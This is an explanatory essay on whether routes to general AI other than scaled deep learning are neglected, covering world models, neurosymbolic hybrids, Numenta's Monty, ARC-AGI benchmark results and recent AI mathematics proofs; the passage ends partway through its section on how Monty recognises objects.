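# Alternatives to deep learning as routes to artificial general intelligence, and whether they are neglected

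## What does it mean to call a route to general intelligence neglected?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to learn and do the range of mental tasks that people can. Most of the money and talent now devoted to building one goes into training very large neural networks to predict text and then refining them, the method behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A minority of researchers, with a few wealthy backers, think other routes deserve much more effort than they get. These routes include machines that learn by sensing and moving, agents that learn only from their own experience, and systems that reason with explicit rules and programs.

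One of the backers is Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency billionaire who co-founded the Astera Institute, a non-profit that funds and runs research. In *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026), he told Forbes that "most effort and research… is going in one particular area—transformers", the kind of network inside today's chatbots. A month earlier, Astera had hired Dileep George from Google DeepMind to run its AGI research. In the announcement, *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) called brain-inspired work "underexplored relative to its potential". On this view, commercial investors may be refining one design while better ones go untried. Astera's *Neuro-AI* page describes the institute as "a home to diverse AI research that would otherwise be neglected".

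Yann LeCun, who is nearer the centre of the field, makes a similar complaint. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and left Meta in late 2025 to start a company, AMI Labs. Observer reported that LeCun, speaking at the VivaTech conference in June 2026, called Silicon Valley "LLM-pilled", meaning too sure that large language models will lead to human-like intelligence, and said the result was a "monoculture". Ben Goertzel, whose book *Artificial General Intelligence* helped to spread the term, accuses the commercial industry of "betting everything on copying GPT" in Fast Company's *The AI industry's massive bet on transformer models may not be enough*, but also credits DeepMind with "incredible diversity" among its researchers.

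These critics have different targets. McCaleb objects to the concentration on one network design. LeCun objects to making text prediction the core of an AI system, but he accepts neural networks and even transformers. Meta's V-JEPA 2, a model of the kind he favours, uses transformers. Goertzel thinks companies are duplicating one another's product. To judge any of these objections, a reader needs to know what the dominant method is and how far each rival departs from it.

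### The dominant method

A neural network is a program made up of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells and arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and the weights determine what the network does with an input. During training, the computer compares the network's output with the output its developers want and expresses the gap as a single number, the loss. It then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and nudges the weight in the direction that lowers it. Each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. This procedure is called gradient descent, and deep learning is its use on networks with many layers. Developers do not specify which features the network should look for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that in a network for images,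 early layers may come to detect edges and later ones whole faces.

Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. Its distinctive part, attention, lets the network work out which other words in a passage matter most for interpreting each word. Developers turn a transformer into a large language model (LLM) in stages. In pretraining, the network adjusts its weights to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, which takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Fine-tuning continues the training on narrower material. Much of it now uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The model attempts a mathematics or coding problem, an automatic checker marks the answer, and training adjusts the weights to make successful answers more likely.

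Scaling means improving a system mainly by adding computation, data and parameters (mostly weights). OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and its successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion. By early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains were coming increasingly from the later stages of training and from letting models compute for longer before answering, and less from size alone. Criticism of "just making models bigger" therefore fits 2020 better than 2026, although the newer methods still start from a pretrained transformer.

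Sample efficiency, meaning how little experience a system needs to learn something, comes up in nearly every case for an alternative to deep learning. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer, gives driving as an example. Florida required the writer to complete 50 supervised hours at the wheel before a driving test, whereas Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. The gap is large even after allowing for a new driver's some sixteen years of seeing and moving and whatever evolution supplied before that.

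Continual learning means learning new things one after another, while in use, without losing old ones. LLMs do not normally do this. As *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes, the provider updates the weights centrally every few weeks or months, and they stay fixed while people use the model. Providers are cautious partly because of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when training changes the weights to add new ones. The same weights serve many skills, so a training step that helps with a new task can harm performance on an old one. McCloskey and Cohen described the effect in 1989. According to *CLaaS* (2026), a proposal for letting models learn while in service, it also affects LLMs and worsens as they grow. Partial remedies include mixing examples of old tasks into the new training and changing only a small subset of the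 weights. So people inside deep learning are working on forgetting too.

How much these properties matter depends on what one counts as AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, divides general intelligence into ten faculties, including learning and memory, and compares a system on each with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that falls well short on any one faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people manage. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at a well-educated adult. On that measure GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 57%, with long-term memory among its worst gaps. Forbes uses a looser test, the point at which AI performs tasks as well as humans do. A system that never learned on the job might pass Forbes's test and fail the other two, so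 an alternative that solved continual learning would look less valuable under Forbes's definition than under the others. None of these definitions favours a method. Burnell and colleagues deliberately measure what a system can do, not how it does it, so a rule-based or brain-like machine could qualify.

### How far the alternatives depart from it

The nearest alternatives still use deep learning's neural networks and gradient descent but drop text prediction as the core. LeCun's AMI Labs is building world models, which predict how a situation will change, including in response to an action. His preferred design compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary, so it doesn't have to predict every pixel. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, has founded Ineffable Intelligence on the bet that an agent can become superhuman by learning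 from its own experience, without human examples to imitate.

Hybrids, usually called neurosymbolic AI, join trained networks to explicit rules, programs or search. "Symbolic" refers to the older tradition of writing knowledge down as logic. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, for example, expresses a geometry problem in a formal language, and a rule-following engine deduces consequences while a trained model guides the search. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) cites AlphaGeometry in support of its proposal to build explicit structures for a single field, such as a graph of linked medical facts, generate training examples from them, and teach small specialist models to reason with the result. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus) makes the general case for hybrids and argues against the idea that scaling alone is enough.

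Alternatives to deep learning do not rely on networks that learn end to end by gradient descent. One example is Monty, the software of the Thousand Brains Project, which Jeff Hawkins began at the company Numenta. Monty learns about objects by moving sensors over them, following Hawkins's theory of how the brain's cortex works.

Several other approaches are also relevant, though they are less often called neglected. Whole-brain emulation would copy a particular brain into software, cell by cell. Neuromorphic chips imitate nerve tissue in hardware, mainly to save power. *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025) describes research on them as still fairly sparse despite its long history. Evolutionary search develops programs or network designs through variation and selection. In a survey by the AI researchers' association AAAI (2025), 35% of those who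 answered a question about it thought it a promising route to AI with a physical body.

People disagree about what counts as an alternative to deep learning. LeCun calls world models "a complete change of the blueprints of intelligent systems", while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, dismisses them in *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun* as "just another opaque, uninterpretable neural network". The line between hybrids and ordinary products is also unclear. Jensen and colleagues count attempts to have LLMs call on symbolic tools as neurosymbolic work, and by that standard a chatbot that runs a calculator is already a weak hybrid. Astera is hard to place as well. It presents its programme as a radical departure, but the work may turn out to be fairly close to current practice, since its plans include world models with several layers of hidden variables and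 it is recruiting people with strong machine-learning backgrounds.

The claim of neglect therefore differs by group. Within deep learning, LeCun's and Silver's companies each raised more than $1 billion in 2026, and Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft have world-model projects, so those routes can't be called neglected for lack of funding. For hybrids, the answer depends on the definition. Language models with tools are mainstream, while systems that reason mainly with explicit symbols attract far less money. Outside deep learning, a lack of funding is at least plausible. Semafor's *The Gates Foundation backs an AI wildcard* reported that the foundation awarded Numenta $2.7 million.

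### Too little in total, a small share, or too little for the odds

The word "neglected" also has several meanings, and evidence for one does little for the others.

In the plainest sense, a route is neglected if it has too little money to find out whether it works. Showing this requires comparing its budget, staff and computing with the cost of a decisive experiment, which varies enormously between routes. Developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. World models may prove similarly expensive. Oliver Cameron, whose startup Odyssey builds them, told the publication Transformer that today's are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", and the video they learn from is harder to collect than text. George, by contrast, hopes to have about 30 researchers at Astera by the end of 2026. A sum that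 would barely launch a world-model company could fund a group like Hawkins's for years. A route's total funding is therefore little evidence of neglect until its advocates name an experiment they cannot afford.

McCaleb's remark to Forbes uses a second meaning, in which a route is neglected if it receives a small share of the total. That share depends on what is counted. Capital spending on LLMs includes data centres that serve existing customers rather than research, so an alternative's share of capital spending will look far smaller than its share of researchers. The share of research spending is the most relevant but the hardest to find, because laboratories seldom publish how they divide their research budgets.

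*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) measures the average distance between the vocabularies of scientific papers, where zero means that two papers use the same terms in the same proportions. In physics and mathematics, the average hardly changed after 2022. In computer science, papers became more alike as the field concentrated on deep learning and generative AI. This supports the impression that research has become concentrated, but it doesn't show what share goes to each route, since a field can become more uniform on average while a small part of it grows. Even exact shares wouldn't settle whether the split is a mistake, because if one method works much better than the rest, most of the effort should go to it.

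McCaleb's phrase "relative to its potential" makes the stronger claim, that a route gets less than its expected value warrants. Suppose a route has probability p of reaching AGI at its current funding x, and success would be worth V. An extra dollar is then worth roughly V·dp/dx, and the route is neglected if that figure is higher than it is for the dominant method. A route's share of total funding matters little by this test. As an invented example, let scaling receive $100 billion a year and an alternative $100 million, with success worth the same either way. If a further $1 billion would raise scaling's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, the alternative is badly neglected if the same money would raise its chance by 0.5 points, but not neglected if it would raise it by only 0.02.

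Nobody has measured these quantities, and the people who could estimate them disagree. Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, has put the chance that AGI still needs one or two big new ideas at about 50%. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Forbes that it will take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" rather than a single sweeping one. If those breakthroughs can simply be added to existing models, a separate route is worth less. An alternative that arrives after LLMs have reached AGI is worth only what it adds, perhaps lower cost, lower energy use or better safety. The most useful evidence would be results showing that a route beats deep learning with the same data and computation, and that its lead holds or widens as both increase. One impressive small demonstration is much less useful to a funder because it leaves dp/dx unknown.

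Jensen and colleagues offer a way to act without such estimates. They recommend that governments fund a deliberately mixed portfolio of research, since companies tend to extend what already works. Governments paid for decades of work on neural networks, a once unfashionable idea, as part of such a portfolio and without foreseeing how well they would do. Uncertainty is a good reason to fund several routes, but a funder who accepts this still has to decide how much should go to Monty, to hybrids and to another billion-dollar world-model company.

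## What do critics say scaled deep learning cannot do, and how have their predictions fared?

Many AI researchers doubt that scaling will lead to AGI. AAAI (2025) surveyed the field for a report by 24 senior researchers, published in March 2025. Of those who answered its question on AGI, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve it. The question covered all current approaches, though writers often quote the figure as a verdict on LLMs. The survey had 475 respondents, 67% of them mainly from universities and 19% from companies. About a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and only 55% chose reasoning, so probably far fewer than 475 answered the AGI question.

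The survey predates the models of 2026. The panel's reasons are more useful than the opinions themselves, because later results can support or weaken them. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the abilities the panel found missing: long-term planning, continual learning, a structured memory of past episodes, causal reasoning and interaction with the real world. Other critics say that deep networks need far too much data, can only recombine what people have already written, and fail on unfamiliar problems.

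### Unfamiliar problems

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), Gary Marcus argued that deep networks struggle with unfamiliar problems because they fit patterns to their examples and do well only on cases that lie between them. A symbolic rule doesn't have this limit. A program that computes x = y + 2 gives the right answer for any y, however unlike earlier values it is. Marcus had reasonable evidence in 2022. A Tesla in self-driving mode failed to recognise a person standing in the road with a stop sign. Given a story about someone who mixed a little grape juice into cranberry juice, GPT-3 wrote that the drinker died. In the 2021 NetHack Challenge, based on a game that generates a new dungeon every time, a purely rule-based program outscored the best deep-learning entries by three to one. Marcus also thought scaling might be near its limits, since larger models were becoming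 more fluent without becoming more truthful.

In 2025, researchers at Apple found that reasoning models could solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, with a few discs but not with many. Marcus responded with an essay, "A knockout blow for LLMs", which he quotes in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. He argued that LLMs are no substitute for a proper algorithm, and that anyone who took them for a direct route to an AGI that would transform society for the good was "kidding themselves".

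Testing these claims fairly requires problems that no training set contains. François Chollet introduced a test of this kind in 2019, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but makes the rules harder to combine. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning by playing.

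Several of the objections involve how the games are scored. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the score counts every action on a first attempt, including exploration, and compares the total with a human baseline. A level earns between 0% and 115%, a game's score is a weighted average over its levels, and the final score is the average over all games and can't exceed 100%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says the baseline came from about 500 members of the public and is the median number of actions among those who finished the level. People can solve all the games, but few would get full marks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

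The table below draws on *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's *Results*, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The "standard" setup gives every model the same minimal interface. The "adapted" setup also lets a model keep its private reasoning between moves and summarise a long history.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapted |
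|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 3.0% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Best models at launch | – | under 1% | – |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | – | 0.43% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

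Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% for five years, until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). On ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored 3%, and the test's designers treat anything under 5% as probable noise. Scores rose from there to 95.8% in about eighteen months. On ARC-AGI-3, they rose from under 1% to 100% in eight months.

Marcus's 2022 claim about novelty has done badly as a forecast, and so has the suggestion that progress was about to stall. Marcus could still say that size alone was never going to be enough, since much of the recent progress has not come from size. A narrower version of the objection has held up better. GPT-5.6 solved 92.5% of ARC-AGI-2 but scored only 7.8% on the games, and in October DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.8% on the games. Mastering one unfamiliar format evidently didn't carry over to the next, though the test setup explains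 part of GPT-5.6's gap.

*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also questioned what ARC scores measure. After o3's success on the first version, it argued that the puzzles reward a massive search through combinations of known operations, whereas most real problems don't let anyone try out answers in advance. ARC-AGI-3 partly addresses this complaint by counting every action against the score. ARC Prize still declines to call GPT-6 Astra an AGI, because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the world often lacks.

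### How much data?

Comparing the Florida learner's 50 supervised hours with Waymo's 200 million miles gives one measure of how much more experience machines need. Michael Frank, a psychologist at Stanford, estimated in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023) that LLMs receive ten thousand to a hundred thousand times as much language as a child does.

How much less data children need than language models depends on what one counts. Yann LeCun has said in talks that a four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours and has about two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying roughly a byte a second. That makes about 10¹⁴ bytes, about the same as the text used to train a large model. LeCun uses this estimate to argue that text carries little information compared with sight. But if the estimate is right, it also means that the child has not learned from much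 less data than the model. Both comparisons are imperfect, because much of what reaches the eye is repetitive, and blind children learn to talk and reason without sight.

ARC-AGI-3 instead measures how much experience a system needs to learn a new task after its general training. Chollet's colleagues had expected people to keep a clear lead on this. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, with the adapted setup, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A pretrained model can therefore be more sample-efficient than people on a small new problem, even though it first had to train on a library's worth of text.

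A system that needs little experience can still need a lot of computation. Astra's best run cost about $19,000. The human testers received roughly $13 for each game they attempted, and ARC Prize estimated that the electricity equivalent of their brains' work came to less than a tenth of a cent per game.

The objection about data now matters much less in practice for text, code and screen-based games, because developers pretrain a model once and millions of users then share it. The objection still applies where nobody can collect or generate enough examples, most obviously in robotics, where gathering experience in the physical world is slow and things get broken in the process.

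### Learning after training

The AAAI panel and Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs the startup Unreasonable Labs, both object that a model's weights stay fixed while people use it, whereas a new employee improves over months on the job.

OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 shows how far a system can get around this without changing its weights. The official test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. The model could see a list of recent moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with summaries of earlier play. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. The weights were the same in both runs, and the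 model learned about each game only by writing things down and rereading them.

This sort of learning works within one task and is enough for a puzzle that takes an hour or two, but it is clearly a limited substitute for what a person learns over a career. Summaries lose detail, the record grows, and a model doesn't carry what it works out in one conversation into the next unless other software saves it. ARC-AGI-3 can't show how much that matters, because each game starts from scratch.

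A network's weights can also change after training. Some entrants in the ARC contests adjust them on each puzzle as it arrives, a technique called test-time training, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that such systems can beat pretrained models. These systems don't need to remember a puzzle once they have finished it. A general assistant has to retain what it learns, so it faces catastrophic forgetting as well as loss of plasticity, the tendency of a network to become worse at learning the longer it trains. The objection that networks don't learn in use therefore still holds for anything that takes longer than a session.

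### Grounding in the physical world

The argument about grounding is that a system can't understand the world from descriptions of it. The embodied-AI chapter of the AAAI report, which the computer scientist Alan Mackworth chaired, argues that text leaves out the everyday knowledge writers assume their readers have, and that watching video doesn't teach an agent how to act. An agent with a body can push something and see what happens, so it can test ideas about causes instead of only noticing which events go together. The chapter treats a body as sufficient for learning about causes but not strictly necessary. LeCun holds a stronger view, that scaling LLMs alone will not lead to human-level AI.

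Transformer cites two studies that point in opposite directions on whether a network trained to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models are, can form a model of its world. In one, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small GPT-type network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. They then trained a simple classifier that could read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. When they edited that activity to flip a disc, the network began to predict moves that were legal on the edited board. The second result is more important because it shows that the network used the information about the board that it contained.

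In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi routes in New York until almost every turn the models proposed was valid. But when they reconstructed the street map that the predictions implied, it contained streets that don't exist, some of them crossing over others at impossible angles. When 1% of streets were closed, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

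Later work has refined both findings. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that the Othello network's internal board is easier to read than the original study had suggested if each disc is classified by whether it belongs to the player about to move, instead of by color. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets. It predicted the orbits well, but when they adapted it to predict forces, the implied law of gravity was wrong and differed between samples. Together these studies suggest that prediction sometimes produces a faithful internal model and sometimes a patchwork of shortcuts that fails when conditions change, and accuracy on familiar cases doesn't show which one a network has learned.

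These networks are all small and trained on one kind of sequence, so they provide little direct evidence about current LLMs. In the ARC games, GPT-6 Astra built an explicit model of each world. Its notes recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order, in a shorthand it invented. When ARC Prize ran it in a setup that could execute code, it wrote programs to simulate a maze with moving guards and compared its predictions with what happened. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that such models only repeat descriptions, although a grid maze is very different from a physical setting such as a kitchen.

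Critics' best current evidence concerns physical skill. Marcus reports a February 2026 study from Tufts University of vision-language-action models, which extend LLMs to control robots. On a Tower of Hanoi with three blocks, the best of these models succeeded 34% of the time, against 95% for a hybrid that left the planning to a symbolic program. On a four-block version that none of the systems had seen, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the others failed. The hybrid also used far less energy. The puzzle suits a planner unusually well because it has few legal moves and a known goal, so the result is weaker evidence about tasks such as folding laundry.

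### Recombining and inventing

Cao argues that LLMs can't come up with anything truly new, and compares them to a net whose mesh gets finer with more data and parameters but still has holes. In Cao's view, once training ends, the model can recombine what it has stored but can't add new concepts. Cao's company therefore wants to attach a symbolic procedure that can add them.

A fair test of this is hard to find. Unreasonable Labs cites a strong, light and flexible printed sheet that its platform designed, modelled on a butterfly's wing. But when Transformer's reporter and editor asked Claude Opus 4.8 for the same thing, they got designs that looked passable to them. Scientists had also been publishing work on such structures for decades. Mathematics is a better test, because specialists know which problems are open and a computer can check whether a proof is right.

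Opinion about AI in mathematics changed quickly during 2026. Willison (2026) quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who learned in March that Claude had solved a problem he had worked on for weeks and admitted that opinions about generative AI might need revising. In August, Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, still rated models far below experienced academic mathematicians. That month an Anthropic model tried to solve the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, and made progress only on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged the hypothesis no closer to a solution. Some forecasters expected it to remain unsolved until 2035, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested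 in October that people and AI might solve it together by 2050.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A day later, the groups behind Lean and its library declared "full confidence" in the proof, in a statement quoted in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026).

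Other results came before and after it:

- On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to many hard problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on it for years, called the construction completely new.
- In December researchers at Google and the University of Illinois used Gemini 4 Carbon to prove the three-dimensional case of Hadwiger's 1957 conjecture, that eight smaller copies of any convex solid are enough to cover it. Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026) says the model found the proof with minimal human involvement, and also reports Claude's proof of a 1979 conjecture by Leslie Valiant on the difficulty of algebraic computation.
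- On 4 December OpenAI announced that its model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing infinitely many "exotic" spheres. According to Pravda.ru's *Бесконечность спряталась в четырёх измерениях* (2026), the argument relies on a tool from the 1990s, Khovanov homology. One of the constructions already exists in Lean, but outside mathematicians have only begun to check the papers. Ciprian Manolescu of Stanford, whose own work the argument partly builds on, saw new ideas in it but cautioned that a result counts as proved only after public scrutiny.

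Whether this counts as invention depends on the standard. In March, Tao said that proving the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* recalls. By that standard the proof involved something new, which leaves the question of how much of it came from the model. According to Alpöge's own account, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge chose the general direction, starting from two quite different ideas that had worked together in a simplified setting. Claude then supplied a series of steps that Alpöge had not foreseen, including a crucial and surprising choice of how long a chain of constructions should be, and "far outpaced" Alpöge near the end.

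Human mathematicians also build on earlier tools, so if critics call this proof recombination, the word no longer describes a limit that matters much. Their better objections concern other parts of research. The New York University mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł objects, in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, that mathematicians want to know why a result is true, and the proof doesn't explain this. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages. According to Nakanune.ru, Alexei Khokhlov, a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, thinks networks have solved problems people set but have not yet posed scientific problems of their own. The ARC team hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test a similar ability, the creation of new ideas. Critics were wrong that deep learning cannot produce new mathematics,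 but their claim that it cannot choose which questions are worth asking has not yet been tested.

### Problems with clear answers, and ordinary work

A machine can check whether a proof or a solution to an ARC game is correct, so training can reward success millions of times. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the skill behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and code, in which case models could prove the hardest theorems but struggle to plan a wedding.

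The Remote Labor Index gives some idea of how ordinary work compares. Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often judges rated the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, a sixteenfold rise in about a year, though the model still fell short on nearly three projects in five. In the same table, GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%, although it had nearly saturated ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted setup.

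This is the best available evidence that current models can't do every job, even when the work is received and delivered as files. The index leaves out physical work. It is unclear how long this limit will last, and a critic who called 2.5% a permanent ceiling would already have been proved wrong.

### Do scaffolding and tools count against the critics?

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the minimal interface and 100% with the adapted one. GPT-6 Astra showed a similar gap, and The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributed that model's high score to the harness, the software that controls what the model remembers and which tools it can use. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported researchers' complaint that rival developers had no access to OpenAI's harness.

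When OpenAI raised the issue in July, Chollet drew a sensible line, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out software that was written to beat the test or that contains knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer can switch on and that nobody developed for the test. The adapted setup mostly restores the model's memory of its own thinking. Human players kept their memory throughout, so it is at least as accurate to say that removing the model's memory handicaps it as to say that restoring the memory helps it. A code interpreter is different because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, and ARC Prize treats scores from that setup as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

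How much this helps the critics depends on what they claimed. Those who said that a bare network would never be enough can reasonably point to the memory software, the code and Lean. Marcus has argued for hybrids all along, and a model that writes and runs a maze-solving program is a kind of hybrid. He was right in 2025 that an LLM is a poor substitute for a proper algorithm, but his conclusion looks weaker once the LLM can write the algorithm.

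Whether alternatives are neglected depends on a different claim, that the field needs a new foundation. When inexpensive, general software closes most of a gap in what deep learning can do, that is evidence against the claim, because deep learning can gain the missing ability without starting again. This has happened for memory within a task, exact calculation and checking proofs. It hasn't yet happened for learning that builds up over months on the job, or for physical skill from a modest amount of practice. An alternative that could show either would have a much stronger case for funding than one promoted mainly for reasoning about puzzles.

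## How would a machine learn by sensing and moving?

Supporters of embodied AI promise machines that keep learning during use and pick up physical skills with modest practice, two abilities that scaled networks still lack. They argue that animals gain both by moving their eyes, paws or whiskers and learning how their sensations change as they move. A network that trains on stored text and images never learns this way.

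### The argument from animals and robots

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and let them see only inside a striped drum. One kitten walked round the drum in a harness, and a beam linked it to a basket that carried a second kitten along the same path. Both had nearly the same view, but only the first controlled it. The walking kitten learned to put out its paws as a surface approached and to avoid a drop, but the carried kitten did neither. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment to support the view that all biological perception depends on movement. However, the carried kittens lacked a connection between sight and their own movements, which they acquired after a couple of days of walking freely. The experiment is therefore evidence about guiding action by sight, and weaker evidence about recognising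 things.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, drew a similar lesson for engineering in the 1980s. Robots of the time typically built a map from their sensor readings and planned a route on it before moving, which made them slow. Brooks left out the map and linked sensors directly to motors through simple layers of control, with separate layers for behaviours such as avoiding collisions and wandering. His six-legged robot Genghis could scramble over rough ground without a central plan. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, since a robot that can sense its surroundings again has little need to remember them. The robots moved well, but recognising objects and reasoning about things out of sight seem to require a model, and this approach achieved neither.

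Jeff Hawkins kept Brooks's emphasis on movement but restored the internal model. He built on the work of the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who found that neighbouring cells in the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, work in vertical groups that share their inputs. Mountcastle proposed that mammals became intelligent by repeating this unit, the cortical column, many times. Hawkins's Thousand Brains theory adds that each column is itself a small sensorimotor system. A column receives input from one patch of skin or retina and learns the shape of whole objects by tracking how the patch moves. Thousands of columns then combine their results to identify the object.

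Biologists dispute Hawkins's premise that the column is a universal building block. According to Shortform's guide to his book, researchers have used "column" for several kinds of cell cluster, and columns vary from species to species, which would be odd if they were universal. The engineering could work even if the biology is wrong, so it makes sense to judge the software separately.

### How Monty learns an object

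The software, Monty, is named after Mountcastle. It consists of sensor modules, which turn raw input into a standard message; learning modules, which build and match models of objects; and a motor system, which moves the sensors.

In the version that Leadholm and colleagues tested, the sensor is a simulated camera that measures colour and depth. It covers a patch of 64 × 64 pixels, zoomed in so far that it takes in only a small part of an object's surface. From this patch the sensor module works out a few facts about the single point at the centre, and sends them on as a message:

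φ = (x, R, n)

Here x is the point's location relative to the body. R is the orientation of the surface there, which the module gets from the direction the surface faces and the directions in which it curves most and least. Together, x and R are called the "pose". The last item, n, holds other features, such as colour and how sharply the surface curves.

The learning module builds up an object from a series of points rather than a picture, much as a person with closed eyes could learn the shape of a mug with one fingertip. For a new object, the module sets up an empty three-dimensional coordinate system, called a reference frame, and puts the first point anywhere in it. After each movement, it subtracts the previous location from the current one to get the displacement. It rotates the displacement to allow for the way the object is facing, then adds the result to its last position in the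 frame, a method sailors call dead reckoning. The module then stores the surface orientation and other features at the new position, unless it already has a nearly identical point there.

Monty can learn from a single visit because learning consists of adding an entry to a list, with no loss to reduce or gradient to follow. The project compares this to Hebbian learning, in which connections between nerve cells strengthen when the cells are active at the same time. During learning, the experimenters also gave Monty each object's identity and exact rotation. Monty scanned each object in 14 rotations, which correspond to the six faces and eight corners of a cube.

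### How it recognises one

When Monty has to recognize an object, it has neither piece of information, so the learning module keeps a long list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis consists of an object, its rotation, a position on it, and a score that the project calls evidence.

The list starts with every stored point on every stored object, because the sensor could be touching any of them. For each point, the module calculates which rotations of the object would make the stored surface orientation match the sensed one. Usually two rotations fit, because a line of curvature looks the same from both ends. On a flat or ball-shaped area, no direction of curvature stands out, so the module samples several rotations. Because Monty calculates rotations from what it senses instead of choosing among those seen in training, it can identify an object at an angle it wasn't trained on.

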